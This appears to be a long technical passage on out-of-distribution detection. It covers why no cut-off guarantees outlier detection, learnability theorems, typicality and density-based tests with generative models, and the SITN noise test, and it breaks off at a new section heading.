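Even after all this retraining, the developer has no cut-off, because the search maximises AUROC, which measures only how well the detector's scores rank inputs. The simplest next step is to score in-distribution images with the tuned detector and set the cut-off so that 95% of them are accepted, as Liang and colleagues did.

A cut-off score tuned on the held-out-class networks, which come with labelled outliers, would not work on the original network. With ODIN at a high temperature, a network with eight classes has confidences near 0.125 and the original network with ten classes has confidences near 0.1, so a cut-off from the smaller network would reject every input to the original. A percentage can still be transferred, so the developer could use the smaller networks to measure what share of held-out-class images gets through when the detector accepts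 95% of ordinary images.

That share is a fair estimate for new classes photographed in the same way as the old ones, but it can be far off for other kinds of outlier. In the experiment with 80 CIFAR-100 classes, one network with ODIN accepted 81% of the images from the 20 held-out classes at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At the same rate, and with ODIN tuned separately for each kind of outlier, it accepted 46% of resized Tiny ImageNet pictures, 21% of cropped LSUN scenes and 1% of images made of uniform random noise.

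## Why no cut-off works against every kind of outlier

In that last experiment, the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% while the share of outliers accepted ranged from 1% to 81%, depending on where the outliers came from. A better score can narrow this range for outliers that researchers have thought to test, but no score or cut-off can guarantee good detection of every kind of outlier. This limit applies to any detector, whether or not it uses a neural network.

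### The basic argument

Once its score and cut-off are fixed, a detector divides all possible inputs into a region that it accepts and a region that it rejects. If a source of outliers produces only inputs in the accepted region, the detector catches none of them, whatever its false-alarm rate. This holds even if it rejects 40% of ordinary inputs. Such a source is possible for every detector except one that rejects all inputs.

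Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, prove a version of this in terms of total error. If half of all inputs are OOD, a detector with false-alarm rate F and detection rate D makes a mistake with probability

error = ½(1 + F − D)

A detector is no better than a coin toss, which has an error of ½, whenever its detection rate D is no higher than its false-alarm rate F. For any fixed detector, some outlier distribution makes this happen. Rejecting every input doesn't help, because D and F are then both 1.

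This argument depends on choosing the detector first and the outliers second. If a developer knows the source of the outliers in advance, an excellent detector for that source may well exist.

### An example with six kinds of picture

Suppose only six kinds of picture exist. A classifier's ordinary inputs are the first three kinds, and outliers come from either source A or source B.

| Picture | Score | In-distribution | Source A | Source B |
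|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.02 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Clear truck | 0.05 | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred dog | 0.40 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.45 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| House number | 0.10 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Wolf | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 90% |

With a cut-off of 0.3, the detector rejects blurred dogs and apples. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, and it detects 90% of outliers from source A but only 10% from source B. If half of all inputs are outliers, its total error is 7.5% with source A and 47.5% with source B. If a source produced only wolves, which the detector never rejects, the error would be 52.5%, worse than random guessing.

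Lowering the cut-off to 0.07 catches the house numbers without adding false alarms, but the detector still accepts the wolves. Catching them requires a cut-off below 0.03, which also rejects every truck and raises the false-alarm rate to 40%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common wolves are, and a calibration set of dogs and trucks contains no information about wolves.

A different detector, one that accepted the three kinds of picture that appear in training and rejected the other three, would make no mistakes. With so few kinds, a developer could learn this rule by listing those in the training data. Real training sets contain only a tiny part of what their source can produce, so a detector must also accept many inputs it has never seen. The theory of learnability concerns when it can do this safely.

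### What "learnable" means

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They consider a family of possible situations, each consisting of an in-distribution source and an outlier source. An algorithm sees n labelled in-distribution examples and no outliers, and must choose a detector h from a given set. They measure its risk, the average loss from wrong decisions. For a detector that only accepts or rejects, with every mistake costing 1, and with π again the proportion of OOD inputs, the risk is

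R(h) = (1 − π)F + π(1 − D)

OOD detection is learnable for the family if a single algorithm satisfies

average of [R(chosen detector) − lowest R in the set] ≤ ε(n)

in every situation, where the average is over training samples and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The algorithm therefore has to approach the best available detector, and one rate of improvement has to hold across the whole family. Since nobody knows π in advance, Fang and colleagues mostly require this for every value of π.

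Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable when it must work for every possible pair of in-distribution and outlier sources. This holds for any set of detectors that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting inputs. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a guarantee of learnability can hold for all distributions at once.

The obstacle is that the in-distribution and outlier sources can produce the same inputs. Suppose blurred dogs make up 5% of in-distribution inputs and 50% of outliers. If 1% of all inputs are outliers, accepting blurred dogs adds 0.5 percentage points to the total error rate and rejecting them adds 4.95, so the detector should accept them. If half of all inputs are outliers, accepting them adds 25 points and rejecting them adds 2.5, so the detector should reject them. The right decision depends on π, the share of all inputs that are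 outliers, which can't be determined from the training data.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result that holds even without overlap, for the family of all pairs whose sources never produce the same input. It applies when some detector in the set can accept infinitely many inputs, every input is rejected by at least one detector, and the set has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of inputs that the detectors can divide in every possible way. A finite value normally guarantees that supervised learning works, and neural networks of a fixed size usually have one.

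They prove similar results for AUROC, which needs no cut-off. So in-distribution data alone can't guarantee a good ranking of inputs, even when there is no τ to choose.

### An error floor for any amount of data

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability to non-uniform learnability, which lets the algorithm draw as many examples as it needs, with no limit fixed in advance. They prove that non-overlapping sources are still not enough to guarantee learnability, even with no restriction on the detectors. For any algorithm, some pair of non-overlapping sources makes its expected error at least π(1 − π).

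The proof uses numbers between 0 and 1 instead of pictures. In the first situation, in-distribution inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval. In the second, they leave a tiny gap, and every outlier falls at a single point inside it. A finite sample almost never reveals the gap. If the algorithm accepts a share p of the interval, it wrongly rejects 1 − p of the in-distribution inputs in the first situation. In the second, if the gap is placed at random, it wrongly accepts the outliers with probability p. When a share π of all inputs are outliers, the two overall error rates are (1 − π)(1 − p) and πp. They are equal when p is 1 − π, and both are then π(1 − π). With 10% outliers, that is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error from accepting everything.

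They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, named after a classic result in supervised learning, for algorithms that must settle for a fixed number of examples, N. Imagine 3N small regions of the input space. In-distribution inputs fall evenly in 2N of them and outliers in the other N, but the algorithm doesn't know which regions are which. After N examples, at least N of the in-distribution regions are still unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from the outlier regions. Accepting the unseen regions misses every outlier, for an error of π. Rejecting them rejects at least half of all in-distribution inputs, for an error of at least (1 − π)/2. In the worst case, no algorithm can therefore have an expected error below

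the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2

The generalised theorem covers any family of distributions that can divide almost all of the probability among any number of such regions, in any proportions. This includes families of smooth distributions as well as those concentrated on single points. If the fraction of inputs that are outliers, π, is at most a third, the floor is also π, so switching the detector off gives the best worst-case guarantee.

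### Conditions that make detection possible

The impossibility results hold for very broad families of distributions, but outlier detection can be learnable for narrower ones. In one case that Fang and colleagues identify, the number of possible inputs is finite and the sources of normal inputs and outliers never overlap. A large enough fully connected network can then learn to detect outliers, including when its score is the highest class probability or ODIN's temperature-scaled version of it.

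Digital pictures technically meet this condition, since the number of possible pictures of a given size is vast but finite, but the error floor still applies to them at any realistic amount of data. The argument with 3N regions also works with 3N individual pictures, which means only 150,000 pictures for a training set of 50,000.

Another condition applies when there are finitely many possible in-distribution sources. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each source, one detector is nearly the best available both on the in-distribution inputs and on every outlier source that might accompany them. A third condition limits how concentrated the outliers can be. An equal mixture of in-distribution inputs and outliers must have a density between 1/b and b, relative to a fixed reference measure with a finite total. No outlier source can then have a density above 2b, so the outliers can't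 all fall in one tiny gap. The set of detectors must also be limited in complexity and contain a perfect detector for each situation.

Garov and Chaudhuri give explicit algorithms for several other conditions. All of them assume that the sources don't overlap.

| Further assumption | What the detector accepts | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | no | no |
| Outliers are more than a known distance from all in-distribution inputs | anything within that distance of a training example | yes | if the in-distribution inputs have a known maximum spread |
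| The density of one of the two sources changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | small cells containing one, or enough, training examples | yes | if the in-distribution inputs have a known maximum spread |
| The in-distribution region is convex (it has no holes or dents) and the inputs have a density | the smallest convex region around the training examples | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

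Under the distance assumption, the detector never accepts an outlier, and its false-alarm rate falls as the training set grows. But the amount of data may be enormous. For inputs in n dimensions with maximum spread R and minimum distance t to the outliers, the proof divides the space into fewer than M cells, where

M = (2√n · R/t)ⁿ

and the number of examples it calls for is roughly M/ε · log(M/ε) for an error of ε. If R is ten times t, M is 800 in two dimensions, about 10 to the power 18 in ten dimensions, and about 10 to the power 9,353 for CIFAR-10 pictures. This is an upper bound, and photographs probably occupy very few of the cells, so the real requirement could be far smaller. Detectors also tend to measure distance between a network's features, which have fewer dimensions than the pixels and may separate outliers better. Nobody can confirm that separation for outliers that haven't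 arrived yet.

Fang and colleagues left open when it is feasible to detect outliers close to the training data. The condition on gradually changing densities partly answers this. If the in-distribution density changes gradually and is zero wherever outliers occur, it must also be low near them, so a detector can reject low-density regions while rejecting few in-distribution inputs. It is unclear how to check this condition for photographs or find the maximum rate of change.

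### Defining outliers without an outlier distribution

Seleznova and colleagues avoid the problem by redefining OOD inputs as those outside the support of the in-distribution source, which is roughly the set of inputs that the source can produce. They argue that the choice of outlier source shouldn't determine whether an input is OOD, because it doesn't affect whether the classifier labels that input correctly. They also take the in-distribution source to cover the inputs that the classifier can label correctly, which brings their definition close to OOD by competence.

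The ideal detector is then the same for every outlier source, but the developer still has to find the edge of the support from a finite sample. Seleznova and colleagues prove a partial guarantee. Suppose each input's features form a vector with three entries, and the vectors for all in-distribution inputs lie in one plane. If a new input's features lie outside that plane, and the features vary continuously around that input, the input is certainly outside the support. If its features lie in the plane, the input could be inside or outside the support. If the in-distribution features fill all three dimensions, the method can't identify any outliers.

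In practice, the developer has to estimate the plane. Let q be the share of a feature vector's squared length that lies within the estimated plane, so that a low q is unusual. The guarantee still holds if

q < 1 − 2e/(λ − e)

where e is the maximum error in the estimated covariance matrix of the features and λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the true one. This is a model-driven cut-off, and it needs no outliers. However, it depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know exactly, and once e reaches a third of λ it certifies nothing. The GradPCA detector, which applies the idea to a network's gradients, leaves its working cut-off for the user to supply.

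Rejecting only inputs outside the support can also accept too many inputs. A bell curve is positive everywhere, so no input is outside its support, however improbable. A developer who wants to reject very improbable inputs as well again has to choose a cut-off for how improbable they must be.

### What in-distribution data can guarantee

The false-alarm rate depends only on the detector and the in-distribution source, so a developer can estimate it from a calibration set and adjust the cut-off τ until the rate is acceptable.

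The detection rate also depends on where the outliers come from. Two hospitals could have identical in-distribution scans and very different outliers. Any rule that uses only in-distribution scans would give both the same cut-off, which might catch every outlier at one hospital and none at the other.

Without assumptions about the outliers, no detector can guarantee a detection rate above its false-alarm rate. An outlier source might produce the same mixture of inputs as the in-distribution source, and any detector would then reject inputs from both at the same rate. A detector that ignores its input and rejects 5% of everything at random already achieves the best possible guarantee at that false-alarm rate, because it catches 5% of outliers from any source.

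Tests with real images show how much the detection rate can vary between kinds of outlier. Seleznova and colleagues tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, on a pretrained CIFAR-100 classifier. Its FPR95 was 0.4% for pictures of textures and 82% for iSUN scenes. FPR95 usually means the share of outliers missed when the cut-off is set to give a 5% false-alarm rate, so the same cut-off would have produced both figures. For GradPCA, another detector, the figures were 3.4% and 57%.

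A developer can promise a minimum detection rate after restricting which outliers the promise covers. For example, suppose a developer tests a detector on a large reference collection of unfamiliar pictures and finds that it accepts 1% of them. The developer then assumes that no kind of picture is more than ten times as common among future outliers as in this collection. If that assumption holds, the detector will miss at most 10% of future outliers.

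### The reply that real outliers are not adversarial

Selfies sent to a food classifier don't seek out the classifier's blind spots. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that their own analysis lets an adversary choose the situation after seeing the algorithm, whereas nobody does this in ordinary benchmarks. They suggest that an analysis of average error might give more positive results and help to explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. (They also suggest using batches of unlabelled test inputs, a setting with an impossibility result of its own that comes up under deployment.)

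To calculate an average, someone has to decide how likely each outlier source is. If source j has weight wⱼ and detection rate Dⱼ, the average detection rate is

w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

This weighted average equals the detection rate on a single pool of outliers drawn from each source in proportion to its weight. Using an average instead of the worst case therefore means assuming one particular outlier distribution, the pool. In the example with six kinds of picture, a cut-off of 0.07 catches all outliers from source A and 10% of those from source B. The average detection rate is 91% if A has a weight of 0.9 and B has 0.1, and 19% if the weights are swapped.

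The reply therefore has to assume that future outliers resemble the pool, or at least rarely fall where the detector is weak. The absence of an adversary doesn't guarantee this. In OD-test, nobody chose the outliers adversarially, yet cut-offs tuned on one data set did much worse on another. Even an accurate average detection rate is of little use to a hospital whose outliers all come from one faulty scanner, because the hospital's detection rate is the rate for that scanner's outliers.

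Some systems, such as spam filters and face-recognition locks, also face attackers who can be expected to try the worst case. Seleznova and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers crafted inputs whose hidden-layer features closely resembled those of in-distribution inputs.

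## Testing whether an input is typical of a generative model

A generative model can score inputs without any examples of outliers. It learns the distribution of its training data well enough to produce new examples. Some kinds can also calculate a probability density p(x), the probability per unit of volume around an input x. Machine-learning researchers call this the input's likelihood.

### Rejecting inputs of low density

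The oldest rule rejects an input if its density is low. The score is

s(x) = −log p(x)

and the developer can read the cut-off τ from the scores of a calibration set. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994, on the assumption that a model of normal data gives unfamiliar inputs a low density.

On images, this assumption can fail badly. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes how Glow, a generative model, gives SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, give handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothes. In one test, a completely black image had the highest density of any input, although the model never produces black images.

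Newer models have the same problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a recent type of model on CIFAR-10, and the low-density rule had an AUROC of 10.5% when separating CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers. This means that in about nine out of ten random pairs, the model gave the house number a higher density than the photograph. No value of τ can fix this, because any cut-off that rejects most of the house numbers also rejects most of the photographs.

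The rule works well on other pairs of data sets. When Bomatter and colleagues trained the model on house numbers and used CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, the AUROC was 98.0%. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that a single model trained on Fashion-MNIST had an AUROC of 16.5% against handwritten digits and 99.8% against house numbers.

### Where samples from a Gaussian lie

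Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the failures come from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The simplest example is a standard Gaussian with d = 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has values. Each coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the others. The log-density at a point z is

log p(z) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖z‖²

where ‖z‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, but samples are never found there. A sample's squared distance is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. The distance itself is about √3072, or 55.4, and 99% of samples lie within about 1.8 of that.

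The log-density at the centre is 1,536 (half of 3,072) higher than a typical sample's, so the centre is about 10 to the power 667 times as dense. Samples almost never fall near it because the region around it has so little volume. Between distances of 50 and 55.4 from the centre, the density falls by a factor of about 10 to the power 124, but the volume of a thin shell grows by a factor of about 10 to the power 137.

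Nalisnick and colleagues use a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image to show that an input can have high density without being typical. The grey image has the highest density of any image, yet samples from the Gaussian never resemble it.

The low-density rule accepts everything near the centre. Suppose outliers come from a Gaussian with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.9 in each coordinate. They lie about 49.9 from the centre, and their log-density is about 292 higher than an ordinary sample's, so the rule's AUROC is almost zero. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that directions in which the training data vary little can dominate the likelihood, so a real outlier may get a high likelihood by being closer to the centre in those directions alone.

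### The typicality test

Information theorists use the term "typical set" for the region where a distribution's samples almost always fall. Its definition uses the entropy H, the average of −log p(x) over samples from the distribution. An input is typical if its own value is close to that average:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the standard Gaussian, the left-hand side equals ½|d − ‖z‖²|, so the typical set is a thin shell with a radius of 55.4. Setting ε to about 101 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The left-hand side is 1,536 at the centre and about 292 for the outliers in the example, so the test rejects both. It rejects inputs with unusually high or unusually low density.

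Nobody can write down the typical set of a neural network in this way, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H and ε from data. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and asks whether the batch came from the model's distribution:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training data to estimate H.
2. Draw K batches of M inputs, with replacement, from held-out in-distribution data. Statisticians call this resampling a bootstrap.
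3. For each batch, calculate the gap |average of −log p(x) − H|.
4. Take a high quantile α of the K gaps as the cut-off.
5. In deployment, flag a new batch if its gap is above the cut-off.

This data-driven cut-off requires no outliers, but the user still has to choose the generative model, the batch size M, the quantile α, the number of resampled batches K and a way of estimating H.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive because averages vary less than single values. Suppose that, in the Gaussian example, the log-densities of some outliers average only 40 above normal, with the usual spread. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detects about 6% of these outliers when it checks them one at a time, but 99% of batches of 25. This only works if the whole batch comes from the same source. One selfie among 24 food photographs shifts the batch average by only a twenty-fifth of the difference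 between the selfie's log-density and the normal average.

Nalisnick and colleagues used α = 0.99 and K = 50. The 99% quantile of 50 gaps is at or just below the largest, so one or two resampled batches determine the cut-off. If the cut-off is the largest gap, a new in-distribution batch exceeds it about 2% of the time (1 in 51) instead of the intended 1%. They found that raising K did not markedly change performance. But resampling takes very little compute once the likelihoods are known, so a developer has no strong reason to stop at 50.

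The estimate of H matters more. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged over the training data. The obvious method is to average over samples from the model, since H describes the model's own distribution, but using the training data made outlier detection markedly better in preliminary experiments. For Glow trained on images of clothes, the sample-based estimate flagged no batches of letters from NotMNIST, even with 25 images per batch, while the training-data estimate flagged all of them. Known outliers therefore guided this choice, so the test still relies partly on tuning with sample outliers.

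### Results by model and batch size

The table shows the percentage of batches flagged. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a VAE (variational autoencoder) generates images from a compressed code. The last column gives the range of false-alarm rates over the three batch sizes.

| Model and training data | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
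| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 14 | 100 | 100 | 1–2 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 8 | 69 | 100 | 1–2 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 56 | 100 | 100 | 3–5 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3–5 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 37 | 94 | 96 | 3–4 |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 99 | 100 | 100 | 3–4 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 0–2 |
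| Glow, SVHN | ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0–2 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 | 1 |

With ten images per batch, the test detects every batch of house numbers given to the CIFAR-10 model, a large improvement on the low-density rule. But the results depend heavily on the model. The VAE detects almost every pair of NotMNIST letters, while PixelCNN flags letters less often than clothes, even in batches of 25. A developer without letters to test on could not know which model to use.

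Larger batches don't always help. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, CIFAR images had a smaller gap than held-out faces did, so any cut-off that flagged the CIFAR images would also flag the faces. In general, the test can't detect outliers whose average −log p(x) equals H.

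The food classifier has to decide about one picture at a time, so M = 1 matters most for it. Bomatter and colleagues ran this version with their newer model. Against house numbers, the typicality test raised the CIFAR-10 model's AUROC from 10.5% to 79.0%. Against CelebA faces, it lowered the AUROC from 49.6% to 42.1%, which is worse than guessing. CIFAR-10 photographs have a very wide range of likelihoods and the faces cluster near the middle, so many ordinary photographs are further from the average likelihood than the faces are. The images the test rated most unusual were mostly simple CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

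Researchers still use the single-input test for comparison. For example, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) uses it in a benchmark for recordings of brain activity.

### Errors in the model

In Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, the explanation is that the models are wrong. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the OpenOOD benchmark.)

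The typicality explanation requires house numbers to have a high density under the distribution that CIFAR-10 photographs come from, but in a region so small that none ever turns up. Alternatively, their true density might be zero, and the model might have estimated it badly. Zhang and colleagues find the second explanation more plausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples they took. They concede that this can't be tested.

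They use an example to show how small the error could be. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million pictures and none to 10,000 pictures of house numbers. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the house numbers makes each of them slightly more likely than any real picture, but its average log-likelihood on real pictures falls by only about 0.01 from −13.8155. With 100 house numbers, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average falls by about 0.0001. The model would then generate a house number about once in 10,000 samples, which could explain why people who look at a model's samples see nothing wrong.

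The example works because there are far fewer images of house numbers than real pictures. Zhang and colleagues think something similar may hold for real data, because there are many more possible textured images than smooth ones, and images of house numbers are smoother than most photographs.

They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical sequences of 100 flips have about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence is not typical, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one 75-head sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't be the reason for rejecting the all-heads sequence.

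This is right, but most people would still be suspicious of 100 heads in a row because they can think of another source, such as a two-headed coin, that would always produce it. Similarly, a plain grey picture suggests a broken camera. The suspicion comes from an assumption about which outliers are likely, which we can't get from the coin's own distribution.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, the typicality test can still be useful for correcting a known error. When a model mistakenly gives images of house numbers likelihoods far above the average for its training data, a test that rejects unusually high likelihoods will catch them. But they would expect a good enough model to make this correction unnecessary, because it would assign zero density to every outlier and the low-density rule would then make no errors.

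Some of the evidence supports them. A perfect model would give its samples and the training images the same average log-likelihood, so Nalisnick and colleagues could have used either to estimate H. With Glow, the choice made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN-type model to give outliers a low density, and its likelihoods on ordinary images stayed high. This shows that better solutions exist, although finding this one required training with outliers.

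A suspected cause of misleadingly high likelihoods is the combination of network architecture and maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts a model to give its training data the highest possible density. Bomatter and colleagues used a different training objective, but their CIFAR-10 model still gave house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. Their network used convolutional layers, as Glow does, so the architecture could still be responsible. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between typical and high-density regions, and proposes a different outlier test instead of attributing the problem to the model.

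### Densities depend on the coordinates

Even a perfect model would leave a problem, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density is a probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how the data are represented. If an invertible function f converts an input x into new coordinates, its density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

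where det J(x), the determinant of the matrix of f's derivatives, measures how much f stretches the space around x.

Suppose one image format stores each brightness value as a number x between 0 and 1, and another stores its square root. Both formats contain the same information, but switching from the first to the second multiplies the density by 2√x for each value. This factor is 0.2 for a dark value of 0.01 and 2 for a white value of 1. The density of an all-dark picture therefore falls, relative to that of an all-white picture, by a factor of 10 for each of its 3,072 values, or 10 to the power 3,072 in total. The file format could determine which of the two pictures the low-density rule rejects. A cut-off read from a calibration set would give the intended false-alarm rate in either format, but the rejected pictures would differ.

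Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under weak conditions, some choice of coordinates makes the distribution uniform. Every input then has the same density and a gap of zero, so neither the low-density rule nor the typicality test can tell inputs apart. They also show that other coordinates can give the inputs almost any ranking by density.

They also construct an example from ordinary pixel values. About 99.9% of pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours with a volume of 1,000. White pixels make up 0.1% and fill a cube with a volume of 1, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. A few pixels of one dark grey have a density of 0.0001. Someone looking at the image would see the white pixels as the odd ones, but both rules flag the dark grey ones.

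Zhang and colleagues reply that if outliers have zero density in one set of coordinates, they have zero density in all of them, so no change of coordinates can give them a higher density than real data. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding a little random noise to the images would make the density positive everywhere, and that deep generative models spread some probability over the whole space even without it.

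Le Lan and Dinh have the stronger case about setting a cut-off in practice. A developer never sees a density of exactly zero, only very small estimates, and a cut-off on small positive densities depends on the coordinates. Their argument applies less directly to text, because a language model gives each input a probability instead of a density. That probability still depends on choices such as how to split the text into tokens, the units the model processes.

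They recommend making the assumption about outliers explicit by comparing two densities:

s(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x)

A change of coordinates alters both terms equally, so the score stays the same. The developer has to supply the background distribution, which is a guess about where outliers come from. Bishop's rule amounts to using a uniform background, in which every arrangement of pixels is equally likely and a typical picture looks like static. This fits the low-density rule's success at detecting noise. When Bomatter and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures with four kinds of random noise, its AUROC was about 100% on each.

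### Testing the noise behind a single picture

In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues proposed a test that needs neither batches nor likelihoods. It uses a continuous normalising flow, a generative model that gradually turns random noise into a picture along a path that a neural network has learned. The path is reversible, so the model can also turn a picture back into noise. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this noise is a vector z of 3,072 numbers. If the model is perfect and the picture comes from the training distribution, z is a random draw from the standard Gaussian.

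A simple test would check whether z lies about 55.4 from the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this on Glow. With batches of 25, the model trained on CIFAR-10 flagged every batch of ImageNet pictures but only 35% of house-number batches. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) point out that distance ignores direction. In five dimensions, the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) is at exactly the typical distance but looks nothing like a random draw. The equivalent here is 55.4 followed by 3,071 zeros.

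Bomatter and colleagues treat the 3,072 numbers themselves as a sample. If they come from a standard Gaussian, they should behave like independent draws from one bell curve, so a single picture provides enough data for a statistical test. Their method, SITN, tests two hypotheses.

The first hypothesis, marginal normality, is that the numbers follow a standard bell curve. SITN checks this with the Anderson–Darling statistic. With the numbers in ascending order z₁ to z_D, and Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve below z, it is

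A = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(zᵢ) + ln(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i}))]

A is large if the numbers have the wrong average, spread or shape. The vector with 3,071 zeros would fail immediately.

The second hypothesis, dimensional independence, is that the numbers are unrelated to each other. SITN calculates their power spectrum, which measures how strongly each repeating pattern occurs in the sequence, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. The ratio is 1 for pure noise and higher if some patterns dominate. No single test can find every kind of dependence, and this one detects only correlations between positions in the sequence.

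To combine the two statistics, SITN converts each into a quantile, the share of in-distribution calibration pictures with a lower value, and takes the larger:

S = max(quantile of A, quantile of the spectrum ratio)

A cut-off of 0.95 on S would give too many false alarms, because either of a picture's two statistics can push S above it. If the statistics were independent, the false-alarm rate would be 9.75%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use one half of the calibration set to calculate the quantiles and the other half to find the cut-off on S that gives their target false-alarm rate α. This works whether or not the two statistics are independent.

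They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n calibration pictures,

false-alarm rate ≤ α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

They describe this as strict control, but the bound is loose. With 5,000 calibration pictures, the number in their CIFAR-10 validation set, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, it guarantees only that the rate is below about 20%. Bringing the bound within one percentage point of the target would take about a million pictures. In their experiment, the actual rates were very close to the targets, so the looseness seems to come from the proof. (Conformal calibration, which a later section explains, gives a tighter guarantee for the same kind of split.)

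The table compares AUROCs, in per cent, for single images. DoSE, an earlier method, estimates how common an input's values are on several statistics, including its likelihood.

| Trained on | Outliers | Low density | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 67.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
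| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 91.0 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9 | 65.6 | 77.6 | 98.6 |

SITN is best or nearly best in every row, though its 67.1% for faces against CIFAR-10 photographs is weak. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to CIFAR-10's size because enlarging the photographs would have blurred them and made the two sets trivial to tell apart. In earlier work on another detector, the AUROC for the same pair fell from 99.9% to 50.2% when researchers shrank the faces instead of enlarging the photographs.

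SITN also had the highest average AUROC at distinguishing ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from versions with 19 kinds of corruption, at 85% compared with 69% for the typicality test. It did worst on reduced contrast (60%) and fog (64%), and reached 97% on JPEG compression. If OOD is defined by class, however, rejecting JPEG-compressed pictures is a false alarm, because compression doesn't change their class.

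Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to this test too. They prove that a change of coordinates can leave a Gaussian distribution unchanged while swapping an ordinary point with an unusual one. Two perfect flows could therefore map the same picture to different noise vectors, one typical and one not. A flow that matches the Gaussian can still make an outlier look typical, so SITN's good results depend on the kind of mapping these networks learn.

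Real flows are also imperfect. This doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, because the calibration pictures pass through the same flow as later inputs, but it does make the detector miss more outliers. The flow in these experiments, for example, couldn't turn large patches of plain background into proper Gaussian noise, even in CIFAR-10 pictures. Pictures with such patches get high scores, so the cut-off has to be higher to keep the false-alarm rate at its target, and the detector misses outliers that score just below it.

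## Cut-offs from fitted probability models

Some detectors fit a simple probability model to something smaller than the whole images modelled in the previous section, such as a classifier's features or scores, and calculate the cut-off from that model. The calculation needs no outliers and, in principle, no calibration set. But it depends on the model being right, and with hundreds of features a small error can greatly change the false-alarm rate.

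### Distance in standard deviations

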